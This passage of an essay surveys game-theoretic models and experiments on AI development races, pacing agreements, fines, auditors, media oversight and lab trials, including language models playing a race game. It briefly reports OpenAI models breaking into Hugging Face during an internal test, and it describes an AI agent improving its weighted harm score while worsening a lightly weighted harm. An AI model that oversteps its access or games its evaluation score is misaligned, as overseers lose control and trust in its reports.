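Such a signal also shows only what a player wants, not how competent it is. Kydd later defined trust as a belief that the other side "prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation", a definition that Wheeler (2008) quotes and criticises. Wheeler draws on the philosopher Martin Hollis, who held that trust requires people to give up some advantage to themselves, which a pure egoist will never do. The objection has some force for companies, since a company that prefers to cooperate this year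 may not after a change of owners.

### Safety as the price of speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that every team races and ask how much safety each gives up. Their model has n teams. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

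A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The paper compares three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. In the first case, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. The table uses the paper's formulas with μ set at 2, so skill matters much more than recklessness.

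| Teams | Enmity | Disaster, nothing known | Disaster, own capability known | Disaster, all capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous than a team with a one-in-two chance, and the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the only two teams in a race. Enmity between teams is also dangerous, because a team that dreads its rival's success will accept more risk to prevent it.

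More surprisingly, knowing each other's capabilities can make teams less careful. When all capabilities are public, a leader ahead by Δ can take at most a fraction Δ/e of full precautions, where e is the enmity between teams. If it took more, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes 30% of full precautions and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A team that didn't know how close the race was would not have this reason to cut precautions.

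When teams know only their own capability and skill matters enormously, however, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and they are unlikely to beat many rivals. When skill matters little and enmity is low, publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

The model applies best to a race with a finishing line, after which nothing the losers do matters. Each team chooses only once, so none can see a rival being careful and respond in kind. The model's implications about transparency depend heavily on this assumption.

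### When pacing can sustain itself

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment and react to each other. They wrote the paper in response to Amodei's first essay on pacing, and their model is the most relevant of these to the rules proposed in 2026.

Each firm picks a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) may grow as the leader gets further ahead of the threshold.

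A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. The model assumes that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if both advance. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

Pacing here means advancing along the threshold at speed g. Suppose both firms start at the threshold. If they pace together, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) with no risk, and the profit stream is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)). If they race together, profits grow faster, at α − β, but disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger with an effective hazard, h, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the actual hazard, which may rise. Racing is then worth 1 / (r − (α − β) + h).

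Comparing the two, joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that both firms give up by pacing together, and the left-hand side is the risk they avoid.

In the paper's example, α is 2, β is 1, g is 1/2 and r is 3, so the cutoff for the effective hazard is 0.5. With an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 and racing 0.345, so both firms prefer to pace. If the hazard were 0.4, racing would be worth 0.417 and both would prefer to race.

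### Wanting to pace is not enough

Firms that prefer joint pacing won't necessarily do it. When both slow, each loses some growth but benefits from its rival slowing too. A firm that slows while its rival races gets no such benefit. It gives up growth at the rate (1 − g)α, which is the second cutoff. In the example this rate is 1.0, twice the sacrifice of slowing together.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What both firms prefer | What can last |
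|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Pacing | Pacing or racing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing | Pacing, while constant racing by both cannot |

At low hazard, joint pacing fails because either firm can race alone. A firm that does so sets the frontier, so it faces the same risk as if both had raced and earns at least as much. Trust would not help here, since neither firm wants to slow down. But the only harm from a disaster in the model is lost profit. The public would lose much more, and might want a rule at hazard levels where the firms do not.

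Between the cutoffs, the situation is much like the assurance game. The paper gives an example in which one firm is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival is at 0.10. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the leader does well to stay at the threshold and let it catch up. If the rival will keep racing regardless, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing, and 0.3448 by racing immediately. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race. Even when the rival will pace, the leader has to give up its lead, whereas Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay only while it thinks it has a significant lead.

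Above the upper cutoff, a leader will slow down for a while even if its rival never does. While its lead lasts, it alone decides whether the frontier crosses the threshold, and it values the safety more than the lead.

Threats can also partly replace an enforcer. Each firm could pace as long as both have always paced, and race forever after either one breaks the pattern. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth more to the firms than racing. But both firms could equally well race from the start, and the model doesn't determine which they will do. An outside body could help just by announcing a date and a speed that each firm expects the other to follow.

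Faster safety research also helps. If the hazard were 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, raising g from 1/2 to 3/4 would lower the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5. This would move the firms from the middle region to the top one, where constant racing can't last.

### What hidden progress does

Everything so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. But developers keep models internal for some time before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. A firm that stops pacing can race unseen for that long. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead of L(1 − g), which the rival can't close because both are now racing at full speed.

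In the example, where the hazard is a flat 0.9, a firm gains by cheating if its rival takes long enough to notice. Pacing is still worth 0.400, while cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.382 with a lag of 0.3, and 0.410 with a lag of 1. (One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.) The firm keeps pacing only if the lag is below about 0.61. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff, it can last however long the lag is.

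The paper concludes that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator such as METR. This supports the first of Amodei's three steps, but only if the evaluator's findings reach rivals, because the threat of retaliation works only if the rival learns of the breach. An evaluator who reports only to the company's board, in confidence, does not shorten the lag before a rival finds out.

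The lag model also leaves out any profit or danger that an internal AI model creates before the firm deploys it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a model that speeds up its maker's research is useful before any customer sees it. Hidden progress is therefore probably worse than the lag model implies.

### Why the models disagree about transparency

Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are usually safer when they know less about one another, while Fudenberg and Koh find that visible progress makes pacing easier. The models differ mainly in what a team can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a team learns how close the race is and then makes one choice, so it can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a team can watch what its rival does, reward restraint and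 punish a breach. Armstrong and colleagues partly anticipate this in a footnote, where they concede that secrecy can hinder trust and therefore agreements.

An inspector could try to get the benefit of both by telling rivals whether a developer is following the rules but not how good its unreleased models are. The separation would be imperfect, since a report that a company has just reached a capability threshold reveals a lot about its position in the race.

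Information about a rival's conduct can also make stopping harder. In their July paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can stop for good but aren't sure whether their rival is rational or the kind that never stops. Two rational firms might plan to stop on the same date. But if news of a stop travels quickly, each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so the joint stop fails. In one illustration, each firm gives its rival about an 8% chance of being rational. A joint stop is possible when news takes more than roughly 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. With faster news, stopping is impossible until the average delay falls below about 0.56. The 8% figure reflects the very high danger assumed in the illustration and doesn't show how much trust real companies need. The range between the two thresholds is still a warning to anyone designing inspections, because a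 moderate improvement in monitoring could make matters worse.

### What the models cannot show

Nobody has measured α, β, g or the hazard for the real AI industry, so we can't use the formulas to determine which region the developers are in. The formulas also don't predict which equilibrium companies would choose in the middle region.

Some results also depend on how the danger works. In the September model, a higher hazard favours pacing, because a firm that slows down can wait for safety to catch up. In an extension of the July paper, the danger remains even after everyone stops, and a uniformly higher hazard prolongs the race because the firms have less of a future to protect. Which assumption is closer to the truth for AI depends on whether alignment research can make existing AI models safe, which is a technical question outside game theory.

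In the September model, safety research also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If Amodei is right that the AI models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, g depends partly on how advanced the frontier is, and pacing too early would slow safety research too.

A choice between two moves also oversimplifies cooperation. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies can cooperate by degrees or defect unintentionally, and that others may not be able to tell whether a company has kept an agreement. A firm following the threat strategy would have to decide whether an accident like the one at Hugging Face was a breach that called for racing forever.

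Unlike the firms in the September model, real developers disagree about how dangerous their technology is. With the numbers used above, a firm that believes the effective hazard is 0.9 wants to pace. A firm that believes it is 0.4 expects to do better by racing, even with strong evidence of its rival's good faith.

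## Game models with an enforcer added

An enforcer can make racing less profitable by penalizing it, even for a developer that isn't worried about the danger. How large and reliable the penalty has to be depends on which game the developers are in.

### A fine and a chance of detection

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game between Lab A and Lab B now include an enforcer that detects racing with probability d and then fines the lab F, measured in the same units as the payoffs. A lab that races therefore faces an expected fine of dF.

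In the prisoner's dilemma, racing was worth 1 more than pacing, whatever the other lab did. Pacing therefore becomes the better choice once dF exceeds 1, and neither lab needs to predict what the other will do.

In the assurance game without a fine, a lab that puts the chance of its rival pacing at p values pacing at 4p and racing at 1 + 2p. An expected fine of dF lowers the value of racing to 1 + 2p − dF, so pacing is at least as good when p is at least (1 − dF)/2. A fine of 4 with a 25% chance of detection lowers that threshold from one half to zero, so even a lab that is sure its rival will race loses nothing by pacing.

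Weak enforcement is much more useful in the assurance game than in the prisoner's dilemma. With an expected fine of 0.9, a lab in the assurance game will comply if it sees more than a 5% chance that its rival will too, down from 50% without the fine. The same fine changes nobody's choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

Enforcers also make mistakes. If there is a probability e that this one wrongly fines a pacing lab, pacing is worth 4p − eF and the threshold becomes (1 − (d − e)F)/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, pacing is now the better choice only if (d − e)F exceeds 1.

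| Fine | Chance of fining a racer | Chance of fining a pacer | (d − e)F | Trust needed in the assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 50% | Race |
| 4 | 25% | 0% | 1 | 0% | Either |
| 4 | 25% | 10% | 0.6 | 20% | Race |
| 8 | 25% | 10% | 1.2 | None | Pace |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | 1.2 | None | Pace |
| 20 | 25% | 25% | 0 | 50% | Race |

Doubling the fine has the same effect on the labs' choices as doubling the gap between d and e. Improving accuracy is better, though, because a lab that obeys the rules still expects to pay eF in fines. This is 0.8 with the fine of 8, and 0.4 with the smaller fine and more accurate inspectors. If the enforcer fines careful labs as often as careless ones, a fine of any size gives labs no reason to be careful.

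The labs need less trust in each other, but they now have to trust the enforcer. Each must believe that inspectors will notice racing, that they will seldom punish a lab that isn't racing, and that the government will collect the fines. A lab that sees a 50% chance of the government waiving a fine of 4 should treat it as a fine of 2, which (with d at 25% and no errors) puts the threshold back up to 25%. Each lab's choice also depends on how it expects the enforcer to treat the other. If Lab A suspects that Lab B has friends at the agency, it will expect Lab B to race.

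This may still be a good exchange, because courts and journalists can examine an agency's past decisions, but nobody outside a company can examine its intentions.

### When the prize is larger than any fine

The payoffs so far were small numbers of similar size. Suppose instead that the first lab to finish wins a prize G that is much larger than any other payoff. Two labs that both pace have an equal chance of winning, so each expects G/2. A lab that races against a pacing rival wins for certain.

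The fine F then has to satisfy dF > G/2, where d is the chance of detection and G is the prize. With a prize of 100 and a 25% chance of detection, the fine must exceed 200, or twice the prize. If the prize is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a court seems very unlikely to impose such a fine. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, which limits F.

If the enforcer instead blocks the racing lab's model, the lab wins only if it escapes detection, so racing is worth (1 − d)G. Pacing is still worth G/2. The prize G cancels out of the comparison, so pacing is better whenever d is above one half, however large the prize. If the rival is racing too, a pacing lab can still win when the enforcer blocks the rival, so pacing is better once the detection rate is above about 41%.

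Blocking does need good inspection. If the enforcer has a 25% chance of detecting a developer that races, racing for a prize of 100 is still worth 75 on average, compared with 50 for pacing. A law that requires approval before every release makes detection easier, because developers have to bring their models to the enforcer. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) point out in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that vaccine makers already work this way. They cannot collect the prize until the authorities approve the vaccine, while the winner of an AI race can usually deploy its system without approval.

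A release rule is weaker if the prize comes from using a model internally to build the next one. The enforcer would then need the power to stop internal use as well. The enforcer's mistakes would also be more serious, since wrongly blocking an honest company could make it lose the whole prize.

### When sanctions help and when they over-regulate

These calculations assume that society wants the labs to pace. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a model in *To regulate or not* in which whether society wants this depends on the level of risk. They used evolutionary game theory, which follows a population of players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. The players don't have to be fully rational or know much about one another.

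In the model, pairs of developers compete over about W rounds for a prize B. A safe developer pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability r a disaster wipes out its winnings. In the main examples, B is 10,000, W is 100, c is 1 and s is 1.5, and the developers also share market revenue of 4 each round.

In a short race, costs and revenue are small enough relative to the prize to ignore. Two safe developers then earn an average of B/2W each per round, while two unsafe developers finish sooner and average (1 − r)sB/2W each. Developers as a group therefore do better being safe when r is above 1 − 1/s, or 33% in the example.

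Safe behaviour does not spread through the population at that point, because an unsafe developer earns (1 − r)sB/W against a safe rival, which earns almost nothing. When developers imitate more successful ones, safe behaviour prevails only if r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%.

In Han and colleagues' model, regulation helps only when the risk is between 33% and 78%, a range they call the dilemma zone. At higher risks, developers are frightened enough to act safely without a rule. At lower risks, they do better by taking the risk, so a rule that stops them is over-regulation.

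Reciprocity does not help in a short race. When Han and colleagues added developers that start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move, the boundaries did not move, because an unsafe rival reaches the prize before retaliation can do it much harm. In a race of a million rounds, market revenue matters more than the prize, and unsafe developers become rare if either disaster or detection is likely enough. The short-race result supports Askell and colleagues' warning about very fast races.

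I would not rely on the 33% boundary for frontier AI. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity falls below it, so applying the example to his figure would suggest that governments should not intervene in the race. That conclusion follows only because the model includes developers' losses from a disaster but no one else's. Suppose each disaster also causes outsiders nine times the loss it causes the developer. The point at which society prefers safety then falls from 33% to about 3%, while developers behave as before, so the dilemma zone covers most of the range that people argue about.

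The boundaries also depend on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that existing game models concentrate on such races, although open and proprietary AI models may continue to share the market. If they do, the prize for coming first is smaller, and a modest sanction has more effect.

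The type of sanction also matters. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, though doing so slows them down too. If the sanction is strong enough to halt both, safe behaviour gains the advantage throughout the dilemma zone. Taking away an unsafe developer's earnings for the round in which it is caught makes no real difference when the prize is large. This fits the comparison of fines and blocks above, since losing one round's earnings is a small fine, while a halt removes the prize.

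Strong sanctions have a drawback in the same model. When safe developers can slow a rival effectively and with little loss to themselves, they also suppress risk-taking at low levels of risk, where it would have been useful. Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid this problem, though they are usually less effective in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues suggest using rewards while the risk is unknown and sanctions once it is clearly high. This is sensible advice for most products, but it is less reassuring for a technology whose first clear evidence of high risk could be a catastrophe.

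### Penalties for broken pledges

A regulator who doesn't know the level of risk could let developers choose whether to accept the rules. In the 2021 model by Han and colleagues, developers can pledge to be safe before they compete, and the pledge takes effect only if both sides make it. Either the other developer or an outside institution can then impose a penalty that slows down anyone who pledges and cuts corners. A developer that refuses to pledge can take risks without penalty. But most developers willing to pledge will also take risks when their rival refuses, so the refuser has fewer careful rivals to exploit.

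*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares this arrangement with no sanctions and with sanctions on all unsafe behaviour. The table shows the general pattern when unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones.

| Risk of disaster | Best for developers as a group | No sanctions | Sanctions on all unsafe work | Sanctions only for broken pledges |
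|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Taking risks | They take risks | Many are needlessly safe | They take risks openly |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Most are unsafe | Fewer are unsafe | Fewer are unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safety | They are safe | They are safe | They are safe |

Pledges do as well as or better than general sanctions in every row, and nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. But they need a substantial penalty. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers pledge falsely and get away with it.

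The result is less favourable to voluntary commitments by AI companies than it looks. A pledge in the model binds until the race is over, but Anthropic could lawfully rewrite its own commitment to pause. The model also assumes that open risk-taking harms no one else. Bova, Di Stefano and Han argue in *Both eyes open* (2023) that voluntary agreements in general cannot replace government targets when harm to outsiders is large, because the signatories ignore that harm. If the danger is a catastrophe, the public most needs to restrain the developer that refuses to pledge.

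### Inspectors with incentives of their own

An enforcer's detection rate depends on how hard its staff look for violations, which costs money. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators who care about their own budgets, as private audit firms might. Users decide whether to adopt an AI product, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Regulators receive income when users adopt AI. They pay k to enforce the rules and a further v whenever they punish a developer.

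Let x be the share of users who adopt AI and y the share of developers who comply. A regulator that enforces the rules does worse than one that does not, by k + x(1 − y)v. This amount is always positive, so regulators learn to stop enforcing and developers learn to stop complying. The size of the fine doesn't appear in the expression, so even if a legislature doubled it, the chance of detection would still fall towards zero.

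Paying regulators a bonus for each violation they catch is only a partial remedy, because once few enough developers cheat, the regulator saves money by not enforcing the rules. If enforcement costs 1, the bonus exceeds the cost of punishing by 5, and everyone uses AI, then enforcement pays for itself only while more than a fifth of developers are cheating.

The other remedy in the paper relies on users who refuse to adopt AI when its regulator has a bad reputation. The regulator's income is then at risk even if no developer is cheating, so it keeps enforcing the rules as long as that costs less than the income it protects. This works only if someone gives users the information they need to tell a good regulator from a bad one.

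Bova and colleagues find a similar weakness in bonuses for private auditors. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and each company sees how thorough its auditor is before deciding whether to be safe. A thorough auditor detects 60% of unsafe companies and costs 1 more to run than a careless auditor, which detects none.

Suppose the government pays an auditor 1.2 for each violation it finds. A thorough auditor deters its companies from cheating, so it finds nothing and loses the 1 it spent on auditing. Auditors therefore become careless, and companies in the dilemma zone remain unsafe. Now suppose the government pays every auditor 1.2 and takes the money back from any that missed a violation. A thorough auditor keeps 0.2 after costs, while a careless one, whose companies cheat, ends up with nothing. Most auditors in the dilemma zone then learn to be thorough, though not all of them.

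Bonuses could also lead to more false accusations, because an auditor who earns money by finding violations has a reason to exaggerate them. In the fining game, that raises e as well as d. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can have the same effect if auditors win future work by finding violations. A scheme for embedded evaluators should not pay them less for finding nothing wrong, because an evaluator that reports no problems for two years may be doing its job perfectly.

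The penalty in this model slows an unsafe company to half the speed of a safe one. Bova and colleagues also consider banning companies, but they think this is unrealistic for firms with a strong foothold, and they cite Microsoft's survival of its antitrust cases. Amodei proposed a power to block individual AI models, which is much milder than banning the companies that make them, so I don't think their doubt applies to it.

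Bova and colleagues also compare the auditors with a government that inspects companies itself and detects the same 60%. The government eliminates unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma zone, but they prefer the auditors because the government also punishes risk-taking that is useful in the model. The comparison favours government by assuming that public inspectors never become careless, but it also makes over-regulation look much worse than it would if disasters hurt outsiders. The auditing scheme still requires the state to build its own expertise, because the government must be able to discover what the auditors missed.

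### Users and journalists as a partial substitute

Customers can also punish a developer by refusing its products. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, test how well this works without a government. In their model, users can adopt every AI product, adopt none, or follow a news outlet. A good outlet identifies developers correctly with probability q, and its users pay for the investigation. A bad outlet is free and guesses at random.

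If all users follow the good outlet, a safe developer makes a sale with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. A developer therefore gains from being safe when safety costs less than (2q − 1) times the value of a sale. This threshold is the same expression as (d − e)F, with the lost sale as the fine. If the outlet is 90% accurate and a sale is worth 0.4, the threshold is 0.32. In the full simulations, where some users don't follow the news, cooperation collapses when safety costs more than about 0.25, or when good reporting costs more than about 0.35.

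Even at affordable prices, success depended on where the population began. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried 1,172,286 starting points, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and no users. In the other outcome, the population went round in circles. Good reporting made products safe, so users stopped paying for it and adopted everything. Unsafe developers then returned to exploit them, and users went back to the news. (When the simulation let players occasionally try a new strategy at random, populations could also recover from a complete collapse.)

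*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models the incentives of journalists. A commentator can either pay to investigate a developer or regulator, or guess and be wrong with probability w. If users are listening, investigating is worthwhile for the commentator when it costs less than w times the sum of the reputation gained by being right and the reputation lost by being wrong. A commentator whose guesses are usually right therefore has little reason to investigate, even if the rare mistakes are disastrous.

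Some users could check AI systems themselves. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who repeatedly deal with the same developer and differ in how often they monitor its system's outputs. Despite this monitoring, unsafe developers in the model can persist or even take over when enforcement is weak.

For frontier AI, I think users and journalists are more useful for watching the regulator than for replacing it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues note that their model covers only harm to the person using the product. A customer whose chatbot works well has no personal reason to stop using it, even if the developer is running a dangerous experiment elsewhere, and customers cannot boycott a model that is not for sale.

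### Racing on whatever the rules leave out

A rule may also shift the race, for example from computing power to efficient algorithms or from releases to internal use. Suppose a lab in the prisoner's dilemma has a second route for racing that no rule covers, and that it gains 0.6 from this route instead of 1. An expected fine of 1.2 stops the lab from racing openly, but it switches to the second route because gaining 0.6 is still better than pacing. Whether the public is safer depends on how dangerous the second route is. A less profitable route could easily be more dangerous, especially if inspectors cannot see it.

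Passing an audit does not rule this out. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) analyses an AI agent that chooses actions by a weighted score of several harms. The agent can improve its score while making a lightly weighted harm worse. The paper is about agents rather than companies, but the arithmetic applies to any weighted score. If an audit gives a weight of 0.9 to cyber risk and 0.1 to the risk from internal use, a developer that reduces the first by 2 points and increases the second by 10 improves its score by 0.8, although total unweighted risk has risen by 8.

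In Kapelko's model, a regulator arranges cooperation between developers and spends the fees it collects on alignment research. If too much of that research also makes AI more capable, the scheme speeds up the race, and expanding the scheme does not solve the problem.

The objection is a good reason to avoid narrow rules, but it does not show that rules in general are useless. Developers in a close race already have strong reason to pursue every profitable route. Restricting one route makes the others more attractive mainly by freeing researchers and processors, and some of these may be less useful elsewhere. A capability threshold also leaves fewer gaps than a limit on computing power, because it applies no matter how a developer reaches that capability.

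Even a rule that covers every route does little against a rival the enforcer cannot reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, a large enough fine makes the domestic lab pace while the foreign lab races, so the domestic lab gets a payoff of 0 and the foreign lab gets 4.

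## Laboratory experiments on races, sanctions and trust

Game models assume that players respond sensibly to payoffs, or at least copy others who do well. Experimenters can test this by paying people to play. No one has tested frontier developers this way, but researchers have had volunteers play a simplified AI race, and psychologists and economists have studied for decades how penalties affect cooperation. Their results conflict on whether enforcement can replace trust.

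### An AI race for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They paired the participants and told each pair to imagine they were rival companies in a technological race. 340 people finished the experiment.

In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move at the same time. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. An unsafe move also immediately earned 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival moved safely, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival moved unsafely. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players couldn't plan around a known final round. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players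 who tied split the prize.

Unsafe moves carried a risk only for winners, including tied winners. A winner who had played unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings from the race, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk.

The table uses the paper's formulas to show what players can expect if each sticks to one kind of move for the whole race. The trust column gives the lowest probability of the rival playing safe that a player must believe in for safe play to be worthwhile.

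| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Trust needed | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Unsafe always pays more | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 68% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 3% | 56.4% |

In the 10% version, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so it is not really a dilemma. The 60% and 90% versions are both assurance games, but playing safe requires much more trust at 60% than at 90%. A player who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the rival will play safe should play unsafe at 60% and safe at 90%.

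People did not play that way. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the comparison between 60% and 90% before collecting the data, and they found no clear difference. A separate test of how much each participant liked to gamble did not predict unsafe play either. Unsafe moves were somewhat more common in the 10% version, but that comparison is less reliable because they added this version afterwards and ran it with a different mix of people (69% of its participants were South African, against 23% in the 60% version).

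The null result casts doubt on whether fines would work as they do in the models. An expected fine changes behaviour only if players notice it and adjust, and these players hardly reacted when the maximum chance of losing everything rose by half. A company with a finance department would probably react more.

### Copying the rival

After the registered comparison showed no clear difference, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory analysis is more likely than a registered test to produce chance findings.

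Most clearly, players tended to copy their rivals. In the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high after the rival had just made one, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 66%. In another analysis, which accounted for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect these differences between pairs.

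Players who opened with an unsafe move were more likely to play unsafe later, though this association was weaker after controlling for what happened in between.

The paper's title overstates the evidence on falling behind. After a round in which both players had played safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe play, but this effect was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those ahead slightly more likely to continue. The experiment therefore offers only weak support for the idea that laggards cut corners, though the idea is plausible and fits what Armstrong and colleagues assumed about close races.

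Recklessness is easier for an enforcer to limit if it spreads by imitation than if it comes from fear of falling behind, because stopping one company's reckless project early might prevent several others. Imitation also spreads caution, provided that rivals can see it.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same race (*Humans Are More Diverse*). In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. The rate was 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, almost the same as the human players' 56%, and ranged from 73% to 83% for three Gemini models.

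AI models can match people's average behaviour while playing very differently, which makes them less reliable substitutes for human players, even though they are cheaper and never drop out. When Pham and colleagues grouped the races by their sequences of moves, they found 11 common patterns, and human players used all of them. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of these patterns, and most of the other models kept to a much narrower range than people did.

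A model's moves may not reflect an understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues audited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly in 97.4% of tests, but correctly updated the state of the race in only 22.2% and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 16.7%. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Retelling the game as a different story changed the model's choices in six cases when P meant safe, but in none when Q did. Larger models can probably keep track of a nine-round race, but the audit is a good reason to check before treating their moves as evidence about strategy.

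### Distrustful people who pay for an enforcer

None of these races had an enforcer. In 1986, the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi studied whether people who distrust one another would pay for an enforcer. Japanese participants in groups of four could contribute money to a common pool that benefited everyone. In some groups, they could also contribute to a second fund, which automatically reduced the earnings of whoever had given least to the pool.

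The punishment fund is also a common good, because a member who pays nothing into it still benefits when it makes the others contribute to the pool. It might therefore fail for the same reason as the pool. Yamagishi answered that people who want everyone to cooperate, but doubt that others will do so voluntarily, have a reason to support penalties. Participants with little trust in others did give more to the punishment fund than trusting ones.

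Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 American groups and found the same main results. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese and cooperated more when there were no penalties. The two nationalities did not differ in how much they paid for penalties, though Yamagishi had expected them to. So distrust seems to explain differences in support for an enforcer better between individuals than between countries.

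This is the most encouraging experiment for supporters of common rules. The employees behind Pacing the Frontier behaved somewhat like its distrustful participants. The fund also resembled a regulator more than most laboratory punishments do, because no participant had to decide whom to punish.

### Moving to the group with penalties

Companies can also avoid an enforcer by going elsewhere. The economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in an experiment published in 2006, which also forms the first chapter of Gürerk's 2007 dissertation, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*. The 84 participants played in seven sets of 12, and in each of 30 rounds they chose between a group with sanctions and a group without.

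Each player then received 20 tokens and could put any number into a common project. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. With all 12 players in one group, a player got back only about 0.13 of each token contributed, so keeping everything was the selfish choice. In the group with sanctions, members could then spend a token to take three away from another member or give another member one.

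At first, only 36.9% of players chose the group with sanctions, and they earned an average of 38.1 tokens in the first round, against 44.4 in the group without sanctions. Much of the difference came from heavy punishment of people who had contributed little. But punishment raised contributions, and from the fifth round on, generous members of the sanctioning group earned more than freeloaders outside it. By the last round, 92.9% of players had joined the sanctioning group, and they contributed an average of 19.4 of their 20 tokens. In more than a quarter of moves into the group, the player went directly from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

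Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five of the cities, the results met all their criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64% of people chose the group with sanctions in the last round. That group earned more in both Oxford and Warsaw, but the difference was not statistically significant. In every city, the group with sanctions earned less than the other group in the first round. A government that judged an AI law by its first few months might therefore abandon a rule that would have worked.

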